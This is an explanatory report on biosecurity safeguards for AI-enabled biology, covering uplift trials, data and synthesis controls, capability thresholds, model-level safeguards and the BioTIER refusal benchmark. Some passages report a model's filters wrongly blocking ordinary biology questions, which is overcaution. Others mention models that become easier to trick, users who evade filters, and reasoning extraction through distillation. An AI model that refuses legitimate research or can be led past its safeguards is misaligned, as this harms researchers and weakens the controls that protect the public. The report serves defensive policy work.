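# Proactive secure practices for AI-enabled biological research: what they include and who should adopt them

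## How AI is used in biological research and where it can be secured

Biologists use artificial intelligence (AI) to search the literature, predict how molecules behave, design proteins and DNA sequences, and operate laboratory equipment. Much of this work is dual use, meaning that researchers do it for good purposes, such as developing vaccines, but someone could use the results or tools to cause harm. To reduce this risk, AI companies can test models before releasing them, database managers can restrict access to a small part of their data, DNA suppliers can check what customers order, and research institutions can review experiments before they begin.

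### The design-build-test-learn cycle

Synthetic biology is the engineering of cells and biological molecules for practical ends. Its practitioners describe their work as a cycle of designing, building, testing and learning. For example, researchers who want bacteria to produce more of an enzyme for laundry detergent first design a change to the bacteria's DNA. They build by ordering that DNA and putting it into the cells, and they test by growing the cells and measuring the enzyme. Then they compare the measurements with their predictions and use what they learn in the next design.

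A general-purpose model is a large AI model, such as those behind chatbots, that can reason about many subjects, including biology. The enzyme researchers could use one to summarise papers, draft an experimental plan, write analysis code and work out why an experiment failed.

A biological AI tool has a narrower use, which is to predict or design biological molecules or systems. It is a model trained on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. Its developers trained it on about 200,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined experimentally and placed in a public database. Evo 2, trained on about nine trillion DNA base pairs, can generate sequences as long as a small genome. In the enzyme project, these tools would rank possible changes or propose new ones.

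An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of steps using software tools or laboratory equipment. *From capability uplift to capability governance* (Luhachack, Connell and Berger, 2026) describes one called Robin, which combines agents for literature search and data analysis. It generates hypotheses, proposes experiments, interprets the results and revises the hypotheses. Other agents already direct laboratory robots. An agent can also use a general-purpose model and a biological AI tool in the same task, so a safety assessment of either one alone may miss what they can do together.

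AI speeds up some parts of the cycle more than others. The US National Academies, in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), found the greatest uplift in generating ideas and designs. Uplift means how much better a person performs a task with AI than with other available resources, such as the internet. They also found that AI helps somewhat with learning from data, but doesn't necessarily make it easier to physically make and test a design.

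Later experiments are broadly consistent with this. In one study reviewed by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, novices using AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. In another, a randomised trial with 153 participants, AI did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, though it modestly improved their intermediate progress. The two studies measured different things, and Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such estimates directly. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about what current models can do in laboratory work.

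### Biosafety, biosecurity and data security

Biosafety means preventing accidental exposure to, or release of, biological agents. A technician in the enzyme laboratory practises biosafety when she opens culture flasks inside a ventilated cabinet to avoid breathing in droplets. Biosecurity means preventing the theft, misuse or deliberate release of biological agents, knowledge and tools. The laboratory's staff practise biosecurity when they lock the freezer and count the vials.

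Securing laboratory data and software protects the digital side of the work. If only named staff can change the settings on a networked incubator, an intruder cannot quietly ruin a week of measurements. Cyberbiosecurity is the specialist term for the area where digital and biological risks overlap.

These categories overlap in practice. The World Health Organization's (WHO) *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) treats biosafety and biosecurity as a continuum, with inventory control, restricted access and training serving both. A locked freezer, for example, protects against careless access as well as theft. The guidance places information security under biosecurity, which it defines to include accidental unauthorised access.

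Responsibility for all this usually starts with an organisation's biorisk team, which manages biosafety and biosecurity. The team includes biosafety officers, who oversee daily practice, and the institutional biosafety committee, which reviews and approves work with biological hazards. Digital risks don't fit this arrangement well. *Evaluating laboratory cyberbiosecurity capacity in Morocco* (Linder, Grégoire et al., 2026) points out that biosafety officers are trained to contain pathogens, IT departments to protect networks, and researchers to value openness and reproducibility. Cyberbiosecurity involves all three jobs, but none of these groups is clearly responsible for it.

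### From training data to publication

Other scientists generated the sequences used to train the enzyme project's biological AI tool, funders paid for that research, and databases made the results available. All of them have some control over the training data. They can adopt managed access, which means giving data or tools only to users who have passed checks that grow stricter with the risk. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of control. The vast majority of biological data, including data on detergent enzymes, would have no restrictions, and the strictest controls would cover narrow classes of new data about viruses with pandemic potential.

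The next place to add safeguards is the model itself, which the developer controls. Developers can use data exclusion, which means leaving selected data, such as the genomes of viruses that infect humans, out of the training set. Evo 2's developers did this, and Bloomfield and colleagues report that the resulting model performed poorly on prediction tasks about human-infecting viruses. Developers can also test a finished model for dangerous abilities. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* argues for doing this before deployment, so that developers can add protections first, and for giving priority to abilities that could enable large-scale harm such as a pandemic.

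How well a model can be secured depends largely on how its developer releases it. The developer may offer an API, which lets users send requests to a model that stays on its host's computers. The host, which may be the developer or another company, can check who the users are, block certain requests, keep logs and close accounts. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has kept protein design and other research biology capabilities out of general access in its most capable model.

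The developer of an open-weight model releases its trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. Users don't have to go through a host, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. Of the 57 leading tools assessed in detail, 82.5% had at least one open-source component. The open component may not be the weights, but the figure suggests that controls at a host would miss a fair part of the field.

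Once the enzyme researchers have a digital design, they control it. The tool's developer can still help by having the tool record how the design was made. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* (Aveggio, Carter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for such records, covering the tool's version, the time of use, the operations it performed and the user's inputs. Other scientists could use the record to reproduce the work, and a DNA supplier could use it to judge an unusual order. Low-risk tools would need only minimal tracking. If an AI agent made the design, the laboratory also decides what the agent may do next, and it can require human approval before the agent orders anything.

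When a researcher orders DNA, control passes to the supplier. In synthesis screening, a DNA or RNA supplier checks what a customer has ordered and who the customer is. Staff look more closely at orders that contain a sequence of concern, meaning a genetic sequence that screening rules treat as potentially contributing to harm. The enzyme order should pass screening without trouble.

A harmful design remains a computer file until someone makes it. The National Academies therefore regard screening synthesis orders as an important checkpoint, though it covers only people who use synthesis services. They also call for research into better screening methods, because some AI-designed toxins may escape current checks. A benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA or RNA in the user's own laboratory, removes the need for an outside DNA supplier, so the company that can check the customer is the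 one selling the machine.

The laboratory and its institution control the experiment. The institutional biosafety committee can review the plan, ask for changes or withhold approval, and WHO recommends a second tier of oversight by national regulators for high-consequence work. A researcher may instead send the work to a cloud laboratory, where automated equipment runs experiments submitted remotely by people or AI agents. *Automated Laboratory Security Tiers* (Smith, Hanke and colleagues, 2026) describes remote operation and limited human oversight as defining features of the most automated facilities. The operator therefore needs checks that don't depend on someone watching the experiment. The operator can accept only approved protocols, control which materials a job may use and flag unusual requests.

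At publication, journal editors can ask whether a paper has had a security review, or ask for the most sensitive data to be placed under managed access. The National Academies recount that a 2024 US presidential memorandum directed agencies to bring research institutions and scientific publishers together to write voluntary standards for publishing biological models and datasets. But by the time a journal receives a manuscript, the experiment is over and the authors may already have shared the data online. Funders can act much earlier, and Aveggio and colleagues want them to make built-in biosecurity a condition of their grants.

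Nobody along this route sees the whole project. Holko (2026) argues in *Toward relational biosecurity* that a project can comply with the rules at every step and still produce something that a reviewer who saw all of it would consider unsafe. The usual answer is defence in depth, which means using several independent safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. RAND, a US research organisation, proposed a layered strategy of nine measures in August 2026. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) likewise combines filters on the inputs and outputs of biological design tools with checks on usage records before DNA synthesis.

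Holko objects that safeguards that work separately may fail when combined. If the host assumes that the DNA supplier will catch a dangerous design, and the supplier does not know that an AI tool produced it, both safeguards may fail. Passing information from one control point to the next is part of the remedy, which is a good reason to take usage records seriously.

### What makes a practice proactive

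A practice is proactive when an organisation has it in place before harm occurs, and when a capability or plan triggers it rather than an incident. For example, a DNA supplier that screens every order is acting proactively, unless it started screening only after a customer misused its products.

The National Academies recommend an "if-then" strategy for model capabilities, in which officials decide in advance what to watch for and how to respond. For example, if researchers assemble a certain dataset, evaluators would look for the ability that a model might gain from it. Crossing a set threshold would start a risk assessment and protective measures. Luhachack and colleagues apply the same logic to laboratories. An agent that only drafts literature reviews needs light control. If the enzyme laboratory later connects that agent to a cloud laboratory, the connection should trigger human approval,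 secure logs and institutional review, even though nothing has gone wrong.

A plan can also trigger oversight, as in committee review before an experiment or a July 2026 US policy on high-risk life sciences research. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), the policy covers plans to create or modify certain dangerous agents based on computational work. It does not prohibit purely computational research unless an entity of concern, such as a country of concern, takes part.

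Choosing the trigger is the hardest part. Luhachack and colleagues acknowledge that their examples do not establish validated thresholds. If officials set a threshold too low, unnecessary reviews will delay harmless projects, but if they set it too high, the practice will start too late to be proactive. There should also be a way to relax restrictions once they are triggered. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift their data restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, continuing outbreak, because sharing data quickly then does more for public health.

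### Where specialists disagree

Specialists disagree about whether to act early, where to put the protection, and whether to rely on organisations to adopt it voluntarily.

Both sides of the dispute over when to adopt safeguards largely accept the same facts. Steph Guerra, lead author of the RAND strategy, told Axios that AI's abilities in biology are advancing very fast but have not crossed most dangerous thresholds, which she sees as a reason to build safeguards now. A sceptic could see it as a reason to wait, since restrictions may slow useful science today and, as the Congressional Research Service notes, AI-generated designs may not work. Bloomfield and colleagues also argue for acting early, because their tiered data rules are probably preferable to rules that might otherwise be improvised in reaction to events.

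Where to place protections depends largely on whom they would burden and who could get around them. Bloomfield and colleagues rank data controls among the most powerful options because computing power and coding skill are already widespread. Such controls burden legitimate scientists who need the restricted data, whereas screening puts more of the work on suppliers. Luhachack and colleagues focus on the connections between systems, since linking a model to an agent, a cloud laboratory and loosely controlled data may change the risk more than an advance in any one of them.

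DNA synthesis companies have long screened orders voluntarily, using a common protocol run by an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. In 2026, some of the group's members joined researchers and AI companies in asking the US Congress to make screening mandatory. In November 2026, the White House introduced a policy that requires everyone who receives federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers, but it does not cover buyers without federal money.

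## Whether to act before an incident has happened

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that nobody has yet carried out a biological attack with the help of AI. An organisation that pays for safeguards now is therefore trying to prevent something that has never happened. People who want to act early argue that the harm could be irreversible and that safeguards take too long to build after a warning. People who would rather wait, or adopt only narrow measures, argue that making a weapon is still difficult with or without AI, and that restrictions immediately slow medical research.

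### The case for acting early

In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI said it was unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong safeguards should be. It expected its next models to be able to meaningfully help novices with basic training create a biological threat. OpenAI admitted that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon and could not definitively predict misuse, but it decided to prepare anyway because the stakes were so high.

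Much of the argument for acting before an incident rests on what can't be undone. Nobody can recall a virus once it is spreading between people, and a developer can't recall the copies of an open-weight model. Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* reports that the open model behind the first AI-designed viruses has already been through further training for other tasks. A company that hosts its own model can learn from experience and tighten the controls the next day, but the developer of an open model has to get the decision right before release.

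Safeguards also take time to get working. OpenAI put early versions of its biology safeguards on models such as o3, which it rated below its threshold for high risk. It used the time before a model reached that threshold to improve the software and fix problems in how its staff reviewed suspicious activity. A developer that waited until a model crossed the threshold would be fixing these problems just as the risk became serious.

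Researchers at RAND make the same point about society as a whole. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, wants a layered defence in place before AI's ability to help make weapons becomes undeniable or somebody demonstrates it. Her colleague Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's centre on AI and security, says in the Hindustan Times that nobody knows exactly how fast these abilities will advance or who will try to exploit them first, but that there is an opportunity now to build preventive infrastructure. Nevo's argument requires only a reasonable chance that the abilities will arrive before a defence started later would be ready.

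A finding that AI models pose no immediate risk may not stay true for long. *How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts that in December 2024 a team from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and elsewhere reviewed the research and reached that conclusion about current models. By April 2025, OpenAI had decided that its models were approaching its high-risk level. These judgements don't strictly contradict each other, since the first was about existing models and the second was partly a forecast, made by a company assessing its own products.

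An expert interviewed in Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) agrees that there are many barriers to making a biological weapon, but asks how likely it is that no one will succeed within five years, given how many people now work in the field. Small chances can add up. If 50 groups each had an independent 1% chance of success over five years (both numbers are invented), the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. This argument is weakest on the number of groups, because almost no one who works in biology wants to make a weapon.

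### The case for waiting, or for narrow measures

The opposing case starts from how hard biology is. Jennifer Doudna, who won a Nobel Prize for her work on the gene-editing method CRISPR, said in Bloomberg Originals' *Why AI Hasn't Cured Anything...Yet, According to Jennifer Doudna* (2026) that scientists won't be able to simulate their way to an understanding of the human body and will still need certain kinds of testing. The function of about 40% of the genes in a typical bacterial cell is still unknown. In her experience, chatbots help summarise data and write reports but aren't coming up with new ideas.

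Doudna was discussing medicine and took no position on safeguards, so her remarks don't show that she supports waiting. But anyone trying to cause harm faces the same difficulty, because they still have to build the design and test whether it works.

The virologist Wain-Hobson, in *Academics, it’s so simple. Do no harm*, applies similar reasoning to viruses. The scientists who used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria could train their model on more than 14,000 related genomes. He argues that there would be very little equivalent data for adapting an animal virus to people, and that biologists can't easily predict a virus's behaviour from its genes. He still wants governments to act, and he welcomes the July 2026 US policy on high-risk research because, as he reads it, the policy stops scientists from turning AI-assisted designs into real pathogens. This is a narrow measure that restricts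 the experiment but not the computer work before it.

Attacks are also rare. David Manheim, who founded a research organisation concerned with long-term risks, told Transformer that there is so little terrorism because most people don't want to commit it. Those who do rarely have the expertise and resources to make a biological weapon. This reassuring record mostly comes from a time when people had to find and piece together the information themselves. They can now ask a question and get a single, organised answer, which Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, thinks makes a stark difference.

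Restrictions can hold up useful work as soon as they begin, even if developers can refine them later. The National Academies heard about a group of expert vaccine researchers who wanted to use AlphaFold 3 to develop a vaccine against mpox. The tool's developers had planned to block the design of certain viral sequences, so the researchers had to wait several weeks for access to the API. More recently, Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model with filters that blocked many ordinary biology questions. The Hindustan Times reports that an update in August 2026 cut these false blocks by about 85%.

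Openness matters for treating disease too. For the first six weeks after scientists released the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus, vaccine designers had to rely on educated guesses about the shape of its spike protein. The National Academies expect that AI could now predict the structure of a similar protein in hours. That speed depends on the public database behind AlphaFold. The Academies also note that a single protein, such as an antibody, is much easier to make than a virus. An AI-generated design therefore leaves less work for someone making a treatment than for someone making a virus, so broad limits on design tools could hurt defenders more than attackers.

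Outsiders can also check an open model themselves. When a developer offers only an API, users can't inspect the model or its built-in safeguards, so they have to trust the developer's account of both.

The benefits of restrictions are harder to establish than their drawbacks. The National Academies considered proposals to build guardrails into design tools and record who uses them. They thought these measures could complement existing checks but might be impractical and might not deter more sophisticated actors. *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reports that quite a few scientists consider the current measures sufficient.

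Two commentators quoted in Futurism's *Going Viral* believe the United States can't stop new AI-generated threats and should concentrate on responding faster, using the same AI methods. A quick response is worth having whatever else governments do, and it would also help against natural outbreaks. But it begins after people have fallen ill, so it is a weak reason to give up on cheap forms of prevention.

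### What the uplift trials found

Researchers can test how much AI helps an inexperienced person, which is part of this disagreement. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial that Chan and colleagues reviewed, the largest of its kind. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

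The participants had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Together they stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. But so few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

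Some results suggested that AI helped with parts of the work. In the group with AI, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through each task.

After the trial, the team combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with AI somewhat lowering people's success rate or more than doubling it, though the team estimated an 85.5% probability of some benefit.

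The participants' behaviour helps explain the modest effect. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less. The models also often gave wrong answers in the DNA task, which a novice may not be able to recognise.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in work done entirely on computers. Its 57 participants answered difficult biology questions or completed coding tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. AI raised average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a little more than tripling it. The figure of 4.16 that Chan and colleagues cite from this study is an odds ratio, not the increase in accuracy. Novices with AI also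 beat experts without AI on three of the four question sets with expert scores. Nearly nine in ten AI users gave no indication that its safeguards had caused them difficulty.

This study has important limits. Only ten people answered the written questions, although each answered many, both with and without AI. The experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison with them may not be fair. In one long virology task, AI made no clear difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper. If they're right, much of the uplift came from finding the relevant information.

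Both studies used models from around mid-2025, which are now well out of date. According to the Hindustan Times, Anthropic said in August 2026 that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give operational support on others. This is a company's assessment of its own model. It suggests that the screen-based results are now too low, but does not show whether a novice would do any better in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced models.

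### The limits of biological AI tools, and the bacteriophage experiment

Both trials concerned general-purpose models. The most thorough assessment of biological AI tools, published by the National Academies in 2025, considered three ways someone might misuse them.

The National Academies found that existing tools could design toxins, but expected any resulting harm to be local because toxins don't spread from person to person. Tools might be able to predict particular features linked to disease severity, but they couldn't reliably make an existing pathogen worse because the data were too thin and the biology too complex. No tool could design a new virus from scratch, and the Academies knew of no data set that could train one to do so.

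New work soon challenged the last of these findings. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute in California and their colleagues released a preprint describing complete virus genomes designed by AI. *Science* published the study in August 2026. The viruses were bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria. The New York Times (2026) reports that the team used Evo, a family of models that includes Evo 2, and trained it further on a well-studied bacteriophage and its relatives. The team made 285 of the proposed genomes, and 16 produced working viruses. Some of these multiplied faster than the natural virus.

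The experiment showed that a model can go beyond designing a single protein and write an entire working genome for a simple virus, but not that it can invent a virus unlike anything in nature. The new viruses were more than 90% similar to existing ones, and Oliver Crook, a protein chemist at Oxford who was not involved, told The New York Times that they relied on the same underlying biology. Scientists don't yet know whether the method would work as well for other groups of viruses. Because its developers had excluded some data from its training, Evo could not produce the genome of a virus that threatens people.

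Wain-Hobson asks whether 16 working viruses should count as a success when 269 designs failed. The answer depends on who tests them. A skilled laboratory that can try hundreds of designs needs only one to work, so a success rate of 5.6% may be good enough, but it is a serious obstacle for a novice who struggles to make even one design. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what AI offers well-equipped experts than of what it offers the people in the uplift trials.

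The speed of progress is also uncertain. Allison Berke, an engineer at RAND, told Scientific American that nobody has a good sense of how long it would take for the first signs of an ability to design viruses to become a fully developed ability. She wondered whether it might take a year or six months. Luhachack and colleagues caution that Evo 2's abilities alone don't mean that such models can now design dangerous new pathogens.

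### Deciding in advance what would trigger action

The National Academies proposed an "if-then" strategy for acting early without restricting research on the basis of guesses. They recommended that the US Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute monitor new data as well as new models. A developer can't train a capable model without suitable data, so the data can give an early warning. One of their triggers for action is the discovery of clear links between viral sequences and the severity of disease. Until a trigger occurs, researchers could carry on as normal.

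This answers some of the objections from each side, because officials wouldn't have to wait for an attack and wouldn't restrict a tool just because it uses AI and biology. Luhachack and colleagues extend the idea to benefits. If AI significantly shortened the time between detecting a pathogen and finding a possible treatment, governments could approve emergency partnerships in advance and provide secure computing.

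The bacteriophage experiment shows how hard it is to write a good trigger. One of the Academies' examples is a model that could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", meaning a new virus that can copy itself. The bacteriophages fit that description, but only about one in 18 of the model's designs worked, and the trigger doesn't specify what success rate counts as predictable. The response would be to assess the risk of weapons development, which would take little effort here and would probably find little danger, since the viruses infect only bacteria. When the first step takes so little effort, it would make sense to err on the side of triggering.

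Timing is a bigger problem, because a trigger has to go off early enough for people to build the safeguard before the danger arrives. If a safeguard takes two years to set up and the dangerous ability may arrive six months after the warning, officials need an earlier trigger or should start building now. A host that has already built and tested a filter could wait, because it can switch the filter on quickly. The strategy therefore works best when organisations prepare the slow parts of the response in advance.

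Luhachack and colleagues note that continuous evaluation costs money, that keeping tests up to date takes time, and that too few people can audit these systems. They want studies of whether the proposed measures are cost-effective. Berke told Scientific American that US lawmakers appear to be waiting for a "shocking demonstration" before they act, while another specialist, Tessa Alexanian, said that policymakers worry about too much regulation holding back useful research.

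### When a practice is worth its cost

A simple calculation can show where the two sides part company. A practice pays for itself if:

fall in the probability of harm × size of the harm > cost of the practice

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI-enabled pandemic would cause $1 trillion of harm and that a practice costs $50 million a year. The practice would break even if it lowered the yearly probability of that pandemic by 0.005 percentage points, or 1 in 20,000.

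Someone who favours early action might put the yearly probability at 0.1% and expect the practice to prevent a tenth of that risk. That reduction of 0.01 percentage points is worth $100 million a year, which is more than the practice costs. A sceptic might put the probability at 0.01% and expect the practice to prevent only a fiftieth of that risk, because attackers would find another route or fail anyway. The benefit would be just $2 million a year.

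The cost of a practice has to include the harm it does to useful research. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a natural outbreak in which the practice would delay a vaccine by a week, at a cost of $10 billion. This adds $200 million to the practice's expected yearly cost, which then exceeds the expected benefit even on the assumptions of the person who favours early action. An emergency exemption that removed nine-tenths of the delay would make the practice worthwhile again.

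| Invented case | Yearly probability without the practice | Share of risk prevented | Expected yearly benefit | Expected yearly cost | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours early action | 0.1% | 10% | $100 million | $50 million | Yes |
| Sceptic | 0.01% | 2% | $2 million | $50 million | No |
| Favours early action, one-week vaccine delay | 0.1% | 10% | $100 million | $250 million | No |
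| Favours early action, delay with emergency exemption | 0.1% | 10% | $100 million | $70 million | Yes |

The size of the harm also matters a great deal. If the worst outcome were a local poisoning causing $1 billion of harm, the same $50 million practice would have to lower the yearly probability by five percentage points to be worth its cost. Costly controls are therefore much easier to justify for the few tools and data sets that could contribute to a pandemic than for everything that could help someone design a toxin.

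The two sides disagree most about how much the practice would lower the probability of a pandemic. Few people doubt that a pandemic would be disastrous, and organisations can measure much of the practice's burden by counting blocked requests and days of delay. The reduction in probability depends on how likely an AI-enabled attack is and how much of that risk the practice would remove. In the example, the sceptic puts the first ten times lower and the second five times lower, which makes the expected benefit 50 times smaller.

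A better laboratory trial would help with both. It could randomly assign people to use the internet alone, current models with their normal safeguards, or the same models without safeguards. Comparing the first and third groups would show how much AI helps, and comparing the second and third would show how much of that help the safeguards remove. Hong and colleagues switched off the models' safety filters for everyone who used AI, so their trial couldn't measure the safeguards' effect.

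The new trial should have participants carry out harmless tasks as one continuous project, because Hong and colleagues tested the steps separately and supplied the equipment and materials. It should also include trained biologists, who may gain more from AI than novices do. The trial would need to be much larger. Detecting an increase in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2% would take roughly 320 people in each group, by the standard formula for comparing two rates (with an 80% chance of finding the effect and a two-sided 5% significance level). Easier tasks or more time would reduce that number because more people would finish.

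No trial can measure how many people would try to cause harm, so the probability of an attack would remain uncertain. But an organisation can decide without a precise figure. In the first example above, it only needs to know whether the practice is likely to lower the yearly risk by more than 1 in 20,000.

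## The case for safeguards inside AI models

The main argument for asking developers to act first is that a company hosting an AI model can change it for every user at once. A DNA supplier can check only its own customers, and a biosafety committee can review only its own institution's plans. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of its high-risk biology questions in May 2026. By July the model refused 73.5% of them because Google had begun to block such questions at its API, which required no action from users.

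Developers' safeguards also take effect before a user has ordered any DNA. But each safeguard covers only one model. If someone can get the same help from a model with weaker safeguards, a stricter developer may inconvenience its own users without preventing much harm.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced AI models, groups safeguards by what they do. Developers of general-purpose models have more safeguards to choose from than developers of biological AI tools.

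| What the safeguard does | Example | General-purpose models | Biological AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits what the model is able to do | Data exclusion | Common | Increasingly common |
| Shapes how the model responds | Refusal training | Common | Only a proposal |
| Detects and blocks misuse | Classifiers, account monitoring | Common | Only a proposal |
| Controls who can use the model | Staged release, identity checks | Widely used | Widely used |

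The Forum adds that developers can support other people's defences, for example by telling DNA suppliers about new ways someone might misuse AI.

### Capability thresholds

Developers apply their strongest safeguards only to models that reach a set level of ability, called a capability threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it could meaningfully help someone with basic relevant training create a biological or chemical threat. OpenAI tests for this during training so that it has some warning.

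Refusals make the tests harder to score because a model that declines a question may still know the answer. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) describes how OpenAI handled this with GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of its GPT-6 Astra model for biologists. The model correctly answered 78.3% of the questions in a test of biorisk knowledge. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 85.0%, above the 80% that OpenAI takes as a sign of High capability.

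When a model crosses the threshold, a group of OpenAI's leaders assesses the remaining risk and the strength of the safeguards, and advises management. A board committee oversees the decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. It may delay the release, limit who can use the model or switch off some features.

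When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it turned on the High safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI later treated all three models described in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) as High, including the cheapest. A system card is a developer's description of a model's abilities, tests and safeguards.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) rates both new models High in biology and chemistry, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He doubts that they deserve OpenAI's top rating, Critical, but isn't confident that they don't. OpenAI also found that the new models had become easier to trick into answering harmful requests, and it adjusted the point at which they refuse.

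Marshall and colleagues report that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.8 strong protections because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds who were trying to make known biological weapons. Anthropic judged that the model did not cross a further threshold, CB-2, which concerns helping experts make new ones. Google DeepMind added precautionary safeguards to Gemini 3 Pro because it found that the model had reached an alert threshold, though not the higher critical level.

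One weakness of this system is that the company hoping to sell the model also sets the threshold, runs many of the tests and decides when it has reduced the risk enough.

### How the safeguards work

When someone asks a hosted model for help with a virology experiment, the question may first go through an input classifier, software that estimates how likely a text is to involve something dangerous. Simple classifiers look for keywords. More sophisticated ones are language models trained to apply written rules about what to allow and restrict, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. These checks can slow down the answer and sometimes block legitimate questions.

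If the question gets through, the model's response depends on its refusal training. The developer first trains the model to imitate examples of good responses, including refusals of dangerous requests. People then compare answers to the same question, and the developer uses their preferences to train the model further. Another AI model can make some of these comparisons by following written principles.

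OpenAI trains its models to refuse only some requests about virology or genetic engineering. For dual-use questions from the general public, the models are supposed to give high-level explanations but leave out the step-by-step instructions and troubleshooting advice that a novice would need. Refusal training changes only how a model behaves, so the knowledge is still in the model.

An output classifier can then check the answer before the user receives it. If OpenAI's filters flag an answer as unsafe, they block it and start an automated review, and a staff member looks at the case if necessary.

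Developers also monitor accounts over time to find users who repeatedly seek dangerous information or try to get around the filters. OpenAI may suspend their accounts and, in the worst cases, tell the police. The Frontier Model Forum warns that it is difficult to define suspicious behaviour without invading people's privacy or flagging harmless research.

Before release, expert testers try to defeat these combined safeguards. OpenAI found that most people who are good at breaking software can't tell whether a biological answer is dangerous, and most biologists have little experience breaking software, so it puts both on the same teams for the most sophisticated tests.

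The developer also has to protect the model's weights. A thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's classifiers or account monitoring. OpenAI restricts access to the weights, controls what data can leave its systems and has a programme to detect threats from its own staff.

Someone could also train a new model on a protected model's outputs, and the new model might gain some of the protected model's abilities without its safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that stronger defences reduced one form of this copying. In an internal test, attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

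### How often models refuse what they should

Marshall and colleagues at SecureBio developed BioTIER to measure whether models refuse dangerous questions and answer harmless ones. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 questions, and each question went through three rounds of expert review.

| Class | Questions | What they cover | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow set of the highest-risk topics, such as obtaining live dangerous pathogens | Only specially vetted biosecurity evaluators |
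| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Research with notable potential for misuse, such as general methods of virus engineering | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, and harmless questions on subjects close to dangerous ones | Everyone |

The team tested 52 models from ten developers and asked each model every question ten times. Three other AI models decided by majority vote whether a response contained what the user had asked for. A response that offered only general background counted as a refusal.

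A model for the general public should refuse all 398 questions in the two riskier classes. The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of them. Eight versions of Anthropic's Claude refused more than 90%. The best open-weight model, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B, refused 47.1%. Nearly all the models also shared a gap on one high-risk topic, and most answered every question on it. Marshall and colleagues have kept that topic secret.

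The models did much better with the harmless questions. Most models answered more than 98% of them, and the lowest score was 76.3%. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a similar pattern in a newer model, which answered 99% of the safe questions but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones.

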